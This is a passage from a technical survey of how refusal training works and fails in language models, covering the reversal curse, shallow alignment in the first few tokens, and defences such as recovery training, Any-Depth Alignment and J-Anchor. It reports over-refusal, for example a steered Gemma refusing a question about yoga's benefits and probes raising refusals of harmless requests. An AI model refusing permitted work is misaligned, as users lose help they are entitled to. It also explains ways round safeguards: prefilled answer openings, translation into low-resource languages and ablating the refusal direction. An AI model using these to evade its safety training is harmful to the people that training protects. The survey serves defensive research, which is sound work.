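Paraphrasing a fact in its original order doesn't help the model recall it in reverse. The reverse score was zero with 30 versions of each invented fact, and it stayed at zero with a larger dataset of 40,000 documents and 100 paraphrases per fact.

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

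Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the reversal curse without training on any reversed facts. They added sentences to the training data such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50 per cent of reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

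Their explanation concerns which of the many possible solutions training finds. In a simplified one-layer network, they prove that it tends towards the table of weights with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours tables with a simple structure. For a single pair of names, such a table has four entries:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{A \to A} & w_{B \to A} \\ w_{A \to B} & w_{B \to B} \end{pmatrix}$$

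Suppose the forward fact requires the bottom-left entry to be 1. The norm is smallest when all the other entries are 0, including the reverse link at the top right. Sentences of the form "A is A" and "B is B" also require the two diagonal entries to be 1. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, if the reverse link is 0, but only 2 if it is 1, so the table with the smallest norm now includes the reverse link, although no sentence stated it. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which real models do only approximately at best. That may be one reason the real model stopped at 50 per cent.

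Another approach changes the training objective. In masked training, the model fills in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, an older model trained this way, is immune to the curse. Diffusion language models, which also don't have to work from left to right, may suffer less from it.

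Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared masked training of BERT with a version for next-token models, in which each sentence is preceded by a copy with some words hidden. BERT correctly answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0 per cent. Ordinary next-token training stayed near zero, even though the data gave many other facts in both orders. Both masked methods scored zero when the masking never hid A. They seem to work because they train the model to predict A from B, which ordinary training leaves out.

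Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a link between the two directions inside the trained models. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a probe often couldn't distinguish such a pair from two different facts. This suggests that the models stored each fact twice, once for each direction. But the probe could detect only simple (linear) relationships, so a more complicated link may exist.

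### Shortcuts from correct prefixes

Next-token training can also fail when the training text does contain the prediction that matters. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for some tasks the model never learns to predict each token well, because the correct tokens make a shortcut available. A common criticism of teacher forcing is that in use the model predicts from its own tokens, so small errors accumulate over a long answer, as they do when a model decodes a long cipher. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this criticism assumes the model has learned to predict each token well.

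Their example is a path-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central start node, and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, for instance:

8→2, 7→3, 1→8, 9→4, 7→1, 3→9; start 7, goal 2

The answer is 7, 1, 8, 2. Once the model has the 1, it only needs to find the connection that begins with 1 to get 8, then do the same with 8 to get 2. Only the first step, from 7 to 1 rather than 3, requires looking ahead. The easy way to find that step is to work backwards from the goal, 2, since 8 leads to 2, 1 leads to 8, and 7 leads to 1.

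The model could have learned these backward steps from training on the later nodes, but it quickly learns to predict those nodes by lookup. It then has to learn the whole chain from a single token, the first node, and any wrong step usually gives the wrong node. If there were ten possible operations for each of four steps, the model would have 10,000 combinations to search, with no partial credit for getting three steps right.

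Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, where path length counts the start node:

| Paths | Path length | Guessing | Standard training | Whole path at once | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
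| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first step. On graphs with up to ten paths, all three models then followed the path from that step to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

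They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it still did no better than guessing. So the first node is hard to learn by itself, even without the shortcut. The shortcut removes the training signal that the other nodes could have provided.

### Predicting several tokens, or in another order

Reversing the answer solves the task almost completely, because the model can then look up each node from the one before it. Reversal helps less with addition, but small models still learn three-digit sums faster when they write the last digit first, the order in which people carry.

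In the "whole path at once" column, the model saw a meaningless placeholder instead of the earlier nodes of the answer, so it couldn't use the shortcut. It learned the later nodes first, which suggests it worked backwards from the goal. But the method often failed completely, and the two smaller models, which had no pretraining, solved at most the simplest graphs with it.

A gentler version, multi-token prediction, keeps the correct text in the input but trains the model to predict the next *k* tokens together. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, define it as

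$$p(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_{t+i} \mid h_t)$$

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the model's internal state after token *t*. All *k* predictions start from this state, so the model can't use the first to look up the second. In the example, it has to predict 8 before it has been given the 1. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that networks trained on two tokens at a time do reason backwards from the goal, in graphs with up to five paths.

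The gains are smaller on less artificial tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) tested Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. With the most training data, accuracy was 77.9 per cent when predicting one token at a time, 79.3 per cent with a basic two-token version and 78.4 per cent with a three-token version. The best two-token version, which included further changes to the model, reached 85.7 per cent.

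Changing the training text can also work. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted a later part of the path before the path itself, which helped with longer graphs. A reasoning model could do something similar by writing the path backwards before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend training on intermediate steps where available. They didn't test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether standard training can learn the task.

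### How far the comparison with refusals goes

Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues is closer to refusal training because it concerns behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 1 models on instructions for answering particular questions, along with examples of most of the questions and answers. The models answered more than 80 per cent of the remaining questions as instructed when the instructions gave the question before the answer, but less than 7 per cent, probably by chance, when the instructions gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that").

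Refusals can also depend on the form of the training examples, but perhaps for a different reason. Refusal training already puts the request before the refusal, so the result depends on how the model treats new wordings. In the reversal experiments, models had little trouble with new wordings when the order stayed the same, and training on extra paraphrases did not help them with the reverse order. Training on more varied wordings could therefore improve refusals even though it does not fix the reversal curse.

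## Why refusals are decided in the first few tokens

Refusals are among the most predictable texts a language model writes. When Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, received 330 harmful test requests, 96.1 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a Google model, began 96.7 per cent of its answers with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that these openings account for much of the effect of refusal training. They say the training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens and leaves the later ones much as they were in the base model, which they call shallow safety alignment. Their account covers what happens once a model is going to refuse, but the wording and language of a request affect whether it refuses at all.

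### What a refusal opening does to a base model

If the opening words matter this much, they should also affect how a model with no refusal training answers. Qi and colleagues gave the same requests to base models, supplied the first few words of each answer and let the models write the rest. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
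|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Across the five openings tested, the base Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent. With no opening supplied, the instruction-tuned models gave harmful answers to 0 per cent of requests (Llama) and 2.1 per cent (Gemma). A five-word opening was therefore enough to bring a base model's rate close to that of a model with full refusal training.

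Pretraining explains this, because in ordinary text someone who apologises and says they cannot do something rarely goes on to do it, so a model that predicts text well continues the refusal. A bare "I apologize" can be continued in more ways, which may be why it worked less well. Likewise, an answer that begins without a refusal tends to continue without one.

The probability of any particular answer is a product of two factors:

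$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) = p(\text{opening} \mid \text{request}) \times p(\text{rest} \mid \text{request, opening})$$

Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of starting a harmful answer and, once it has started, a 0.8 probability of finishing it. The probability of a complete harmful answer is then 0.4. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of a complete answer falls to 0.0008, and the model looks safe in any test that only asks it questions. A model that had also learned to abandon a harmful answer partway would get almost the same score on such a test.

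### Comparing two models token by token

To separate the two factors, Qi and colleagues compared each instruction-tuned model with its base model at every position of an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* contains the trained model's probabilities for the next token *v* and *q* the base model's, it is

$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

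In plain words, it is the extra loss, on average, from predicting the trained model's tokens with the base model's probabilities. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Here is an invented example with only two possible tokens at each position:

| Position | Trained model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 2.22 |
| Thirtieth token | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.0008 |

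The researchers needed harmful answers that a well-trained model would hardly ever write, so they generated them with a version of GPT-3.5 that had lost its safeguards. For both Llama and Gemma, they then compared how a model with refusal training and one without it predicted each token of these answers from the same preceding text. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Deep into a harmful answer, the two models predicted nearly the same next token.

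Some of that decline would probably occur anyway, because the earlier words in an answer narrow down the next one, and two models trained on English will often predict the same word. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence as compatible with the broader claim that later training changes behaviour more than knowledge, but only in selected models and settings. It also points out that finding refusal in one part of a network doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added-on filter.

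### Why training stops there

People, or models imitating them, write the supervised examples of refusals, and nobody naturally writes an answer that gives harmful instructions for two sentences and then declines. The examples therefore don't show a model what to do once it has begun a harmful answer.

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill this gap, because the model learns from its own answers, including the bad ones. But it learns only from answers that it actually produces. Let *q* now be the share of answers to harmful requests that open without a refusal, R<sub>refuse</sub> the average reward after a refusal opening and R<sub>other</sub> the average reward after any other opening. The average reward is

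$$J = (1-q)\,R_{\text{refuse}} + q\,R_{\text{other}}$$

Increasing R<sub>other</sub> raises J by only *q* times the increase. If a refusal earns 1, a harmful answer earns 0, and 99.9 per cent of answers open with a refusal, then *q* is 0.001. Even if every other opening leads to a harmful answer, J is already 0.999, and learning to refuse after those openings could add at most 0.001. The model also has few samples to learn from, because only about one answer in a thousand has another opening, and a batch of 64 answers has only a 6 per cent chance of containing one. As the model opens with a refusal more often, both the possible gain and the number of these samples shrink, so it can learn less about what to do after other openings.

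Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After the first few words of a refusal, a base model already predicts the rest well, so training on the later tokens has little to correct. They measured this on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the actual next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off, in both the refusals and the harmful answers.

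Lyu and colleagues also prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions (how much they respond to a small change in the learned values) is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). For a token with probability 0.99, that factor is about 0.14. But they treat measured probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the factor is 1, so the proof no longer implies any weakening. They present the measurements as support for a softer version of the idea.

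*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that early tokens get stronger training signals under every common method because they influence all later predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining has the same sequential loss and models still learn to predict the later parts of long documents well.

The strongest explanation seems to be that the training data lacks examples of answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Even if the later tokens of a refusal produced large updates, they would only teach the model how to continue a refusal. Next-token training teaches the model to continue the text so far, and the refusal data doesn't counteract this after a bad start. The tokeniser has no obvious role. Left-to-right generation does, because the model can't take back its opening, so diffusion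 models may behave differently.

### Training on answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 of the missing examples, each combining a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and an abrupt switch to a refusal. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these examples. Half the time the refusal came at the start, as usual, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They computed the loss only on the refusal, so the model learned to switch to refusing without learning to write the harmful text before it. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with answers it had given before this training.

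The model's divergence from the base model increased greatly at later token positions, as intended. Its ordinary performance fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

This recovery training is only partly effective deep into a harmful answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with such training by starting it 500 tokens into a harmful answer. It refused to continue in 47 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3 per cent. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing alarming words, over-refusal was 12.8 per cent with recovery training and 14.0 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues report that over-refusal rose in the Llama-2 version, so the effect on over-refusal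 seems to depend on the model.

### Training in stages

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a deeper effect without writing any answers that turn back. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. Each example has a safe answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and an unsafe one *y*<sup>−</sup> to the same request *x*, and the loss is −ln σ(*M*), where σ(*M*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*M*</sup>) and

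$$M = \beta \left( \ln \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

The reference model, p<sub>ref</sub>, is a fixed copy from before training, and β is a constant. *M* measures how much further apart the model has moved the probabilities of the two answers. Because *M* depends on the probability of each whole answer, lowering the probability of only the first tokens of the unsafe one is enough to raise it. The strength of each update is proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>*M*</sup>), which is 0.5 at the start but only 0.007 once *M* reaches 5. Training therefore nearly stops on examples that the model already separates well, even if it does so only through the first few tokens.

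Kumar and colleagues changed both the order of the examples and the reference model. To rank the examples from easy to hard, they had the untrained model answer each request and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe one. Training then went through three stages of increasing difficulty, with harder examples added gradually within each stage. At the start of a new stage, the current model became the reference. This resets *M* to zero, so the updates regain their full strength. The gap between safe and unsafe answers jumped at each reset.

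Depth was measured by how much training lowered the natural logarithm of each token's probability in 200 unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Ordinary DPO thus made a typical token in that range about 27 times less likely, while staged training made it about 8,100 times less likely.

The 3.3 also shows that ordinary DPO affects more than the first few tokens. One likely reason is that DPO trains on complete harmful answers, which ordinary refusal examples leave out. But a low probability for the harmful token doesn't show what the model would write instead, so the answers themselves are better evidence. On three safety benchmarks, the average rate of harmful answers was 23.5 per cent with ordinary DPO and 9.9 per cent with staged training.

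The side effects were small. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, two tests of general knowledge and common sense, were within about 3 points of those with ordinary DPO, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero. The main tests used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whose original safety training others had removed. Much larger models remain untested, though the advantage grew with size across Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

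Clean data also mattered. In one popular safety dataset, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated 82.2 per cent of the preferred answers unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two answers was safer. Kumar and colleagues removed pairs whose preferred answer was rated unsafe before training with either method.

### Checking again partway through

Another kind of remedy intervenes while the model is writing, without changing its weights. In chat models, a fixed marker opens the assistant's turn, and in refusal training the decision to refuse always comes directly after it. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if it were starting a new answer. They built two defences on this finding, together called Any-Depth Alignment.

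The generative version pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the answer so far, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the answer stops. Otherwise the program discards the copy and continues the original answer. The other version replaces the 20 tokens with a probe, which uses the model's activations at the marker to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. In the test that started Gemma-2-9B 500 tokens into a harmful answer, the generative version refused in 79 to 94 per cent of cases and the probe stopped at least 99.7 per cent. The activations evidently still contained information about the harm in cases where the model did not go on to refuse.

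A check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds, while the generative version can increase the number of tokens generated by up to 20 per cent. Either way, some harmful text may appear before a check stops it. The probe needs access to the activations, and a user who runs an open model can switch off both versions.

Zhang and colleagues report over-refusal rates on XSTest of 6.2 per cent for the generative version and 0.4 per cent for the probe. Gemma's own rate was 14.0 per cent. The figures for the checks count only their own false alarms, and a user would also meet the refusals that the model writes anyway, so the lower rates aren't evidence that the checks reduce over-refusal.

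Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, retested both versions on newer models and counted refusals in the final answers. They also propose their own method, J-Anchor. These are their over-refusal rates on XSTest:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, generative | 40.8% | 37.6% | 48.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 8.4% | 60.4% | 40.8% |
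| J-Anchor | 7.6% | 16.0% | 6.4% |

The probe causes almost no extra refusals of harmless requests on Llama, but it makes the other two models refuse a large share of them. Yang and colleagues were testing the probe as a rival to their own method, and it might have done better with a more careful setup. Still, the results suggest that anyone using the probe should first measure its false alarms on their own model.

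J-Anchor is based on a measurement of how a model's activations change as a harmful answer gets longer. Yang and colleagues translated activations into words by estimating their average effect on the final prediction. They tracked a refusal signal, based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, based on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened, but only the refusal signal fell to the level of harmless requests. This fits the success of the probe in Any-Depth Alignment.

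J-Anchor records both signals just before the answer begins. If either is strong enough, it sets a target for the refusal signal and adds back whatever is missing as the answer proceeds. Requests that trigger neither signal go through unchanged. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, three undefended models continued harmfully in 83 to 94 per cent of cases. J-Anchor reduced this to at most 2.5 per cent. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, still continued harmfully in 11.5 per cent of cases with J-Anchor, in the only such test reported for it.

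Performance on two sets of maths problems stayed close to normal. On OKTest, another set of harmless requests, over-refusal rose from 11.7 to 17.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, a much larger increase than on XSTest. For Gemma, it rose by 4 points on both OKTest and XSTest. A stronger correction would stop more harmful answers but also increase over-refusal. Corrections in random directions worked almost as well as the real ones for Gemma, so its results are weak evidence that the benefit comes from restoring the refusal signal. They worked much less well in the other models.

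### Models that reason before answering

Yang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Qwen models, so their results don't show whether reasoning changes the pattern. A chain of thought lets a model process the request before it starts its answer, so the decision to refuse might be made during the reasoning instead.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They trained probes on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the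 activations but not yet in the text.

They then cut chains of thought short and sampled eight answers from each. If a share *r* of these are refusals, 4*r*(1 − *r*) measures how open the outcome still is, from 0 when all eight agree to 1 when they split evenly. After 20 per cent of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95 to 5 split. The text often read as if the decision were still open after that point. In 15 to 34 per cent of the chains, it switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer, but 71 to 92 per cent of these switches had no significant effect on the outcome.

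*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), an earlier study, found that reasoning had more influence. It sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning does affect whether the model refuses. For requests where the chain made the most difference, the first few sentences of reasoning, sometimes just the first, usually determined whether a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 would refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

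The two studies are compatible. A probe can be right for most requests while others are still undecided when the reasoning begins, and Yamaguchi and colleagues looked most closely at those undecided requests. For them, the opening of the chain of thought can determine whether the model refuses, as the opening of the answer does in an ordinary model. The results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that training can spread the decision out, though results from one model can't establish that its safety training is the cause.

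Whether a model refuses can also depend on the end of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several reasoning models with incomplete safety training, a probe detected an intention to refuse during the reasoning, but this signal dropped sharply at the fixed markers just before the answer. In those models, recognising a harmful request while reasoning doesn't reliably lead to a refusal.

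Reasoning also does not reliably make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When Ri and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, reasoning did not improve any model's handling of both kinds of request. Special safety training mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safety reasoning, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers on a set of difficult requests from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent, but raised its over-refusal from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent.

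Newer training methods change where a model diverges from the original. *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards a model for its safety reasoning and reports that KL divergence stays high throughout responses to safety-related requests but low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the decision early. Its model first writes an assessment of the request, then a token that records the decision, then the answer. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. A model trained this way no longer depends on a stock apology, but it still has to recognise harmful requests in its assessment.

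## Refusals across rewordings and languages

A model may refuse a harmful request in one wording or language but comply in another. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for such failures of safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned to continue text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but sometimes declining would mean breaking an instruction or writing an unlikely continuation. The rest of the model's training can then outweigh its refusal training. For example, a model that has begun an answer without refusing tends to continue it.

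Mismatched generalisation, which doesn't require such a conflict, occurs when a model understands a wider range of inputs than its refusal training covers. The model understands plain English requests and has learned to refuse the harmful ones. When a harmful request takes a form that the model understands but its refusal training doesn't cover, the model answers it. If the model can't understand the request, its answer is of little use to anyone.

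A model that gets better at reading ciphers will understand more harmful requests that it fails to refuse, unless its refusals generalise equally far. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve these problems and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. In real models, refusal rates vary with the kind of input rather than changing at a sharp boundary, and the differences between languages show how much they vary.

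### How much refusal varies by language

Translation is a good test of mismatched generalisation because it changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and gave them to three instruction-tuned models. They translated the answers back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to judge whether the model had complied. The table shows the compliance rates for six of the languages:

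| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba stands out in all three models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that it was also the only language in the set with clearly scarce resources for language technology, so the result might have been specific to Yoruba. Ivanova added three more languages and tested the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 4.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 61.5 per cent in Yoruba, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik.

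The number of speakers doesn't explain this order, since Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million. Belarusian may benefit from sharing vocabulary and an alphabet with Russian. Tajik is also close to a larger language, Farsi, but is written in Cyrillic rather than Arabic script, so related words in the two languages don't share tokens. The tokeniser might contribute to the gap in this way, and by splitting text in rarer languages into smaller pieces, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

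*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports a similar gap in a commercial model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 per cent in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.

A joint test by government institutes from several countries found a much smaller gap (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable. For both models, every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 per cent in one model and 14 in the other. Results were weakest for deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, where at least one model gave acceptable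 answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

These results are compatible with the larger gaps, because most of the ten languages have far more text online than Bashkir or Tajik, and the test included harmless prompts. A model can answer harmless prompts acceptably without any refusal training, which would bring the scores for different languages closer together.

Refusal rates are also hard to measure in a language that the model writes badly. Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a garbled and useless answer makes the model look more dangerous than it is. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports a compliance rate of 24 per cent and a separate rate of successful attacks of 16 per cent. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests models in African languages, warns of the opposite error, because a poor answer can look like a failure to assist and make the model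 seem safer. The direction of the gap between languages is well established, but its size depends on the measure.

Bengio and colleagues treat the gap as a failure of generalisation, which can occur even when the training signal is perfect. They add that many of the affected languages are spoken mainly in the Global South. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the research, cites a 2024 study in which a model was about three times as likely to produce harmful content when prompted in rarely used languages as in widely used ones, even when users had no hostile intent.

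### One direction for refusal

To find out why refusals fail to carry over, researchers have looked at a model's activations. At each token, these form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the average point for 128 harmful instructions, measured in the markers that follow the instruction, and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones:

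$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, *r*, is a direction in that space. Arditi and colleagues tested whether *r* affects refusal or merely differs between the two groups, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the part of the activations that lay along *r*, refusals fell and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added *r* to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

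These tests show that the direction helps cause refusals, but they don't show that it is the only direction that does. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request, including harmful requests, incomplete requests and those beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

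Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined 30 to 50 per cent of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. A single direction therefore controls safety refusals well but does not describe everything a model does when it declines.

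### The same direction in other languages

Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction taken from English transfers very well to other languages, which suggests that the languages share a refusal mechanism. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in all the languages they tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90 per cent. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba.

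So a model can use the same refusal mechanism in many languages, but harmful requests trigger it more reliably in some than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this depends on how well the model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is high when the points in each group lie close together and far from the other group. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the four other languages they compared.

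The scores only partly support this explanation. Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although Llama complied with 82.9 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 per cent in German. Wang and colleagues think the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group, which raises the score even though the groups are poorly separated. Ivanova's scores for the larger Qwen model fit the explanation better, falling from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

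Ivanova also found limits to the transfer. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24 to 1 per cent in Belarusian, but only from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. Removing a direction is harder to assess in Bashkir and Tajik, because compliance is already so high that it can hardly rise. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

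$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the refusal direction computed from English requests raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99. The gain as a share of the largest possible gain (Δ) was therefore 0.75/0.76, or about 0.99. Removing a direction computed from Bashkir requests had no such effect, even in Bashkir, where compliance fell to 0.72 and Δ was −1.30. Directions computed from Tajik requests did little better.

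Ivanova concludes that only languages with at least partial safety training yield a direction that transfers. The method may partly explain this result. Ivanova reused Wang and colleagues' procedure, which discards harmful requests that don't produce signs of refusal. In a language where the model refuses fewer than one request in ten, few requests remain to average, so the estimated direction could be too noisy to work even if the model has a usable one.

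### Recognising harm and answering anyway

The refusal direction is defined by averages over harmful and harmless requests. In ordinary test data, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so this direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones they refused, using versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

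They compared the activations at the last token of the request and at the last of the fixed markers after it. At the end of the request, the activations mainly reflected harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests it refused resembled harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the markers, the activations mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

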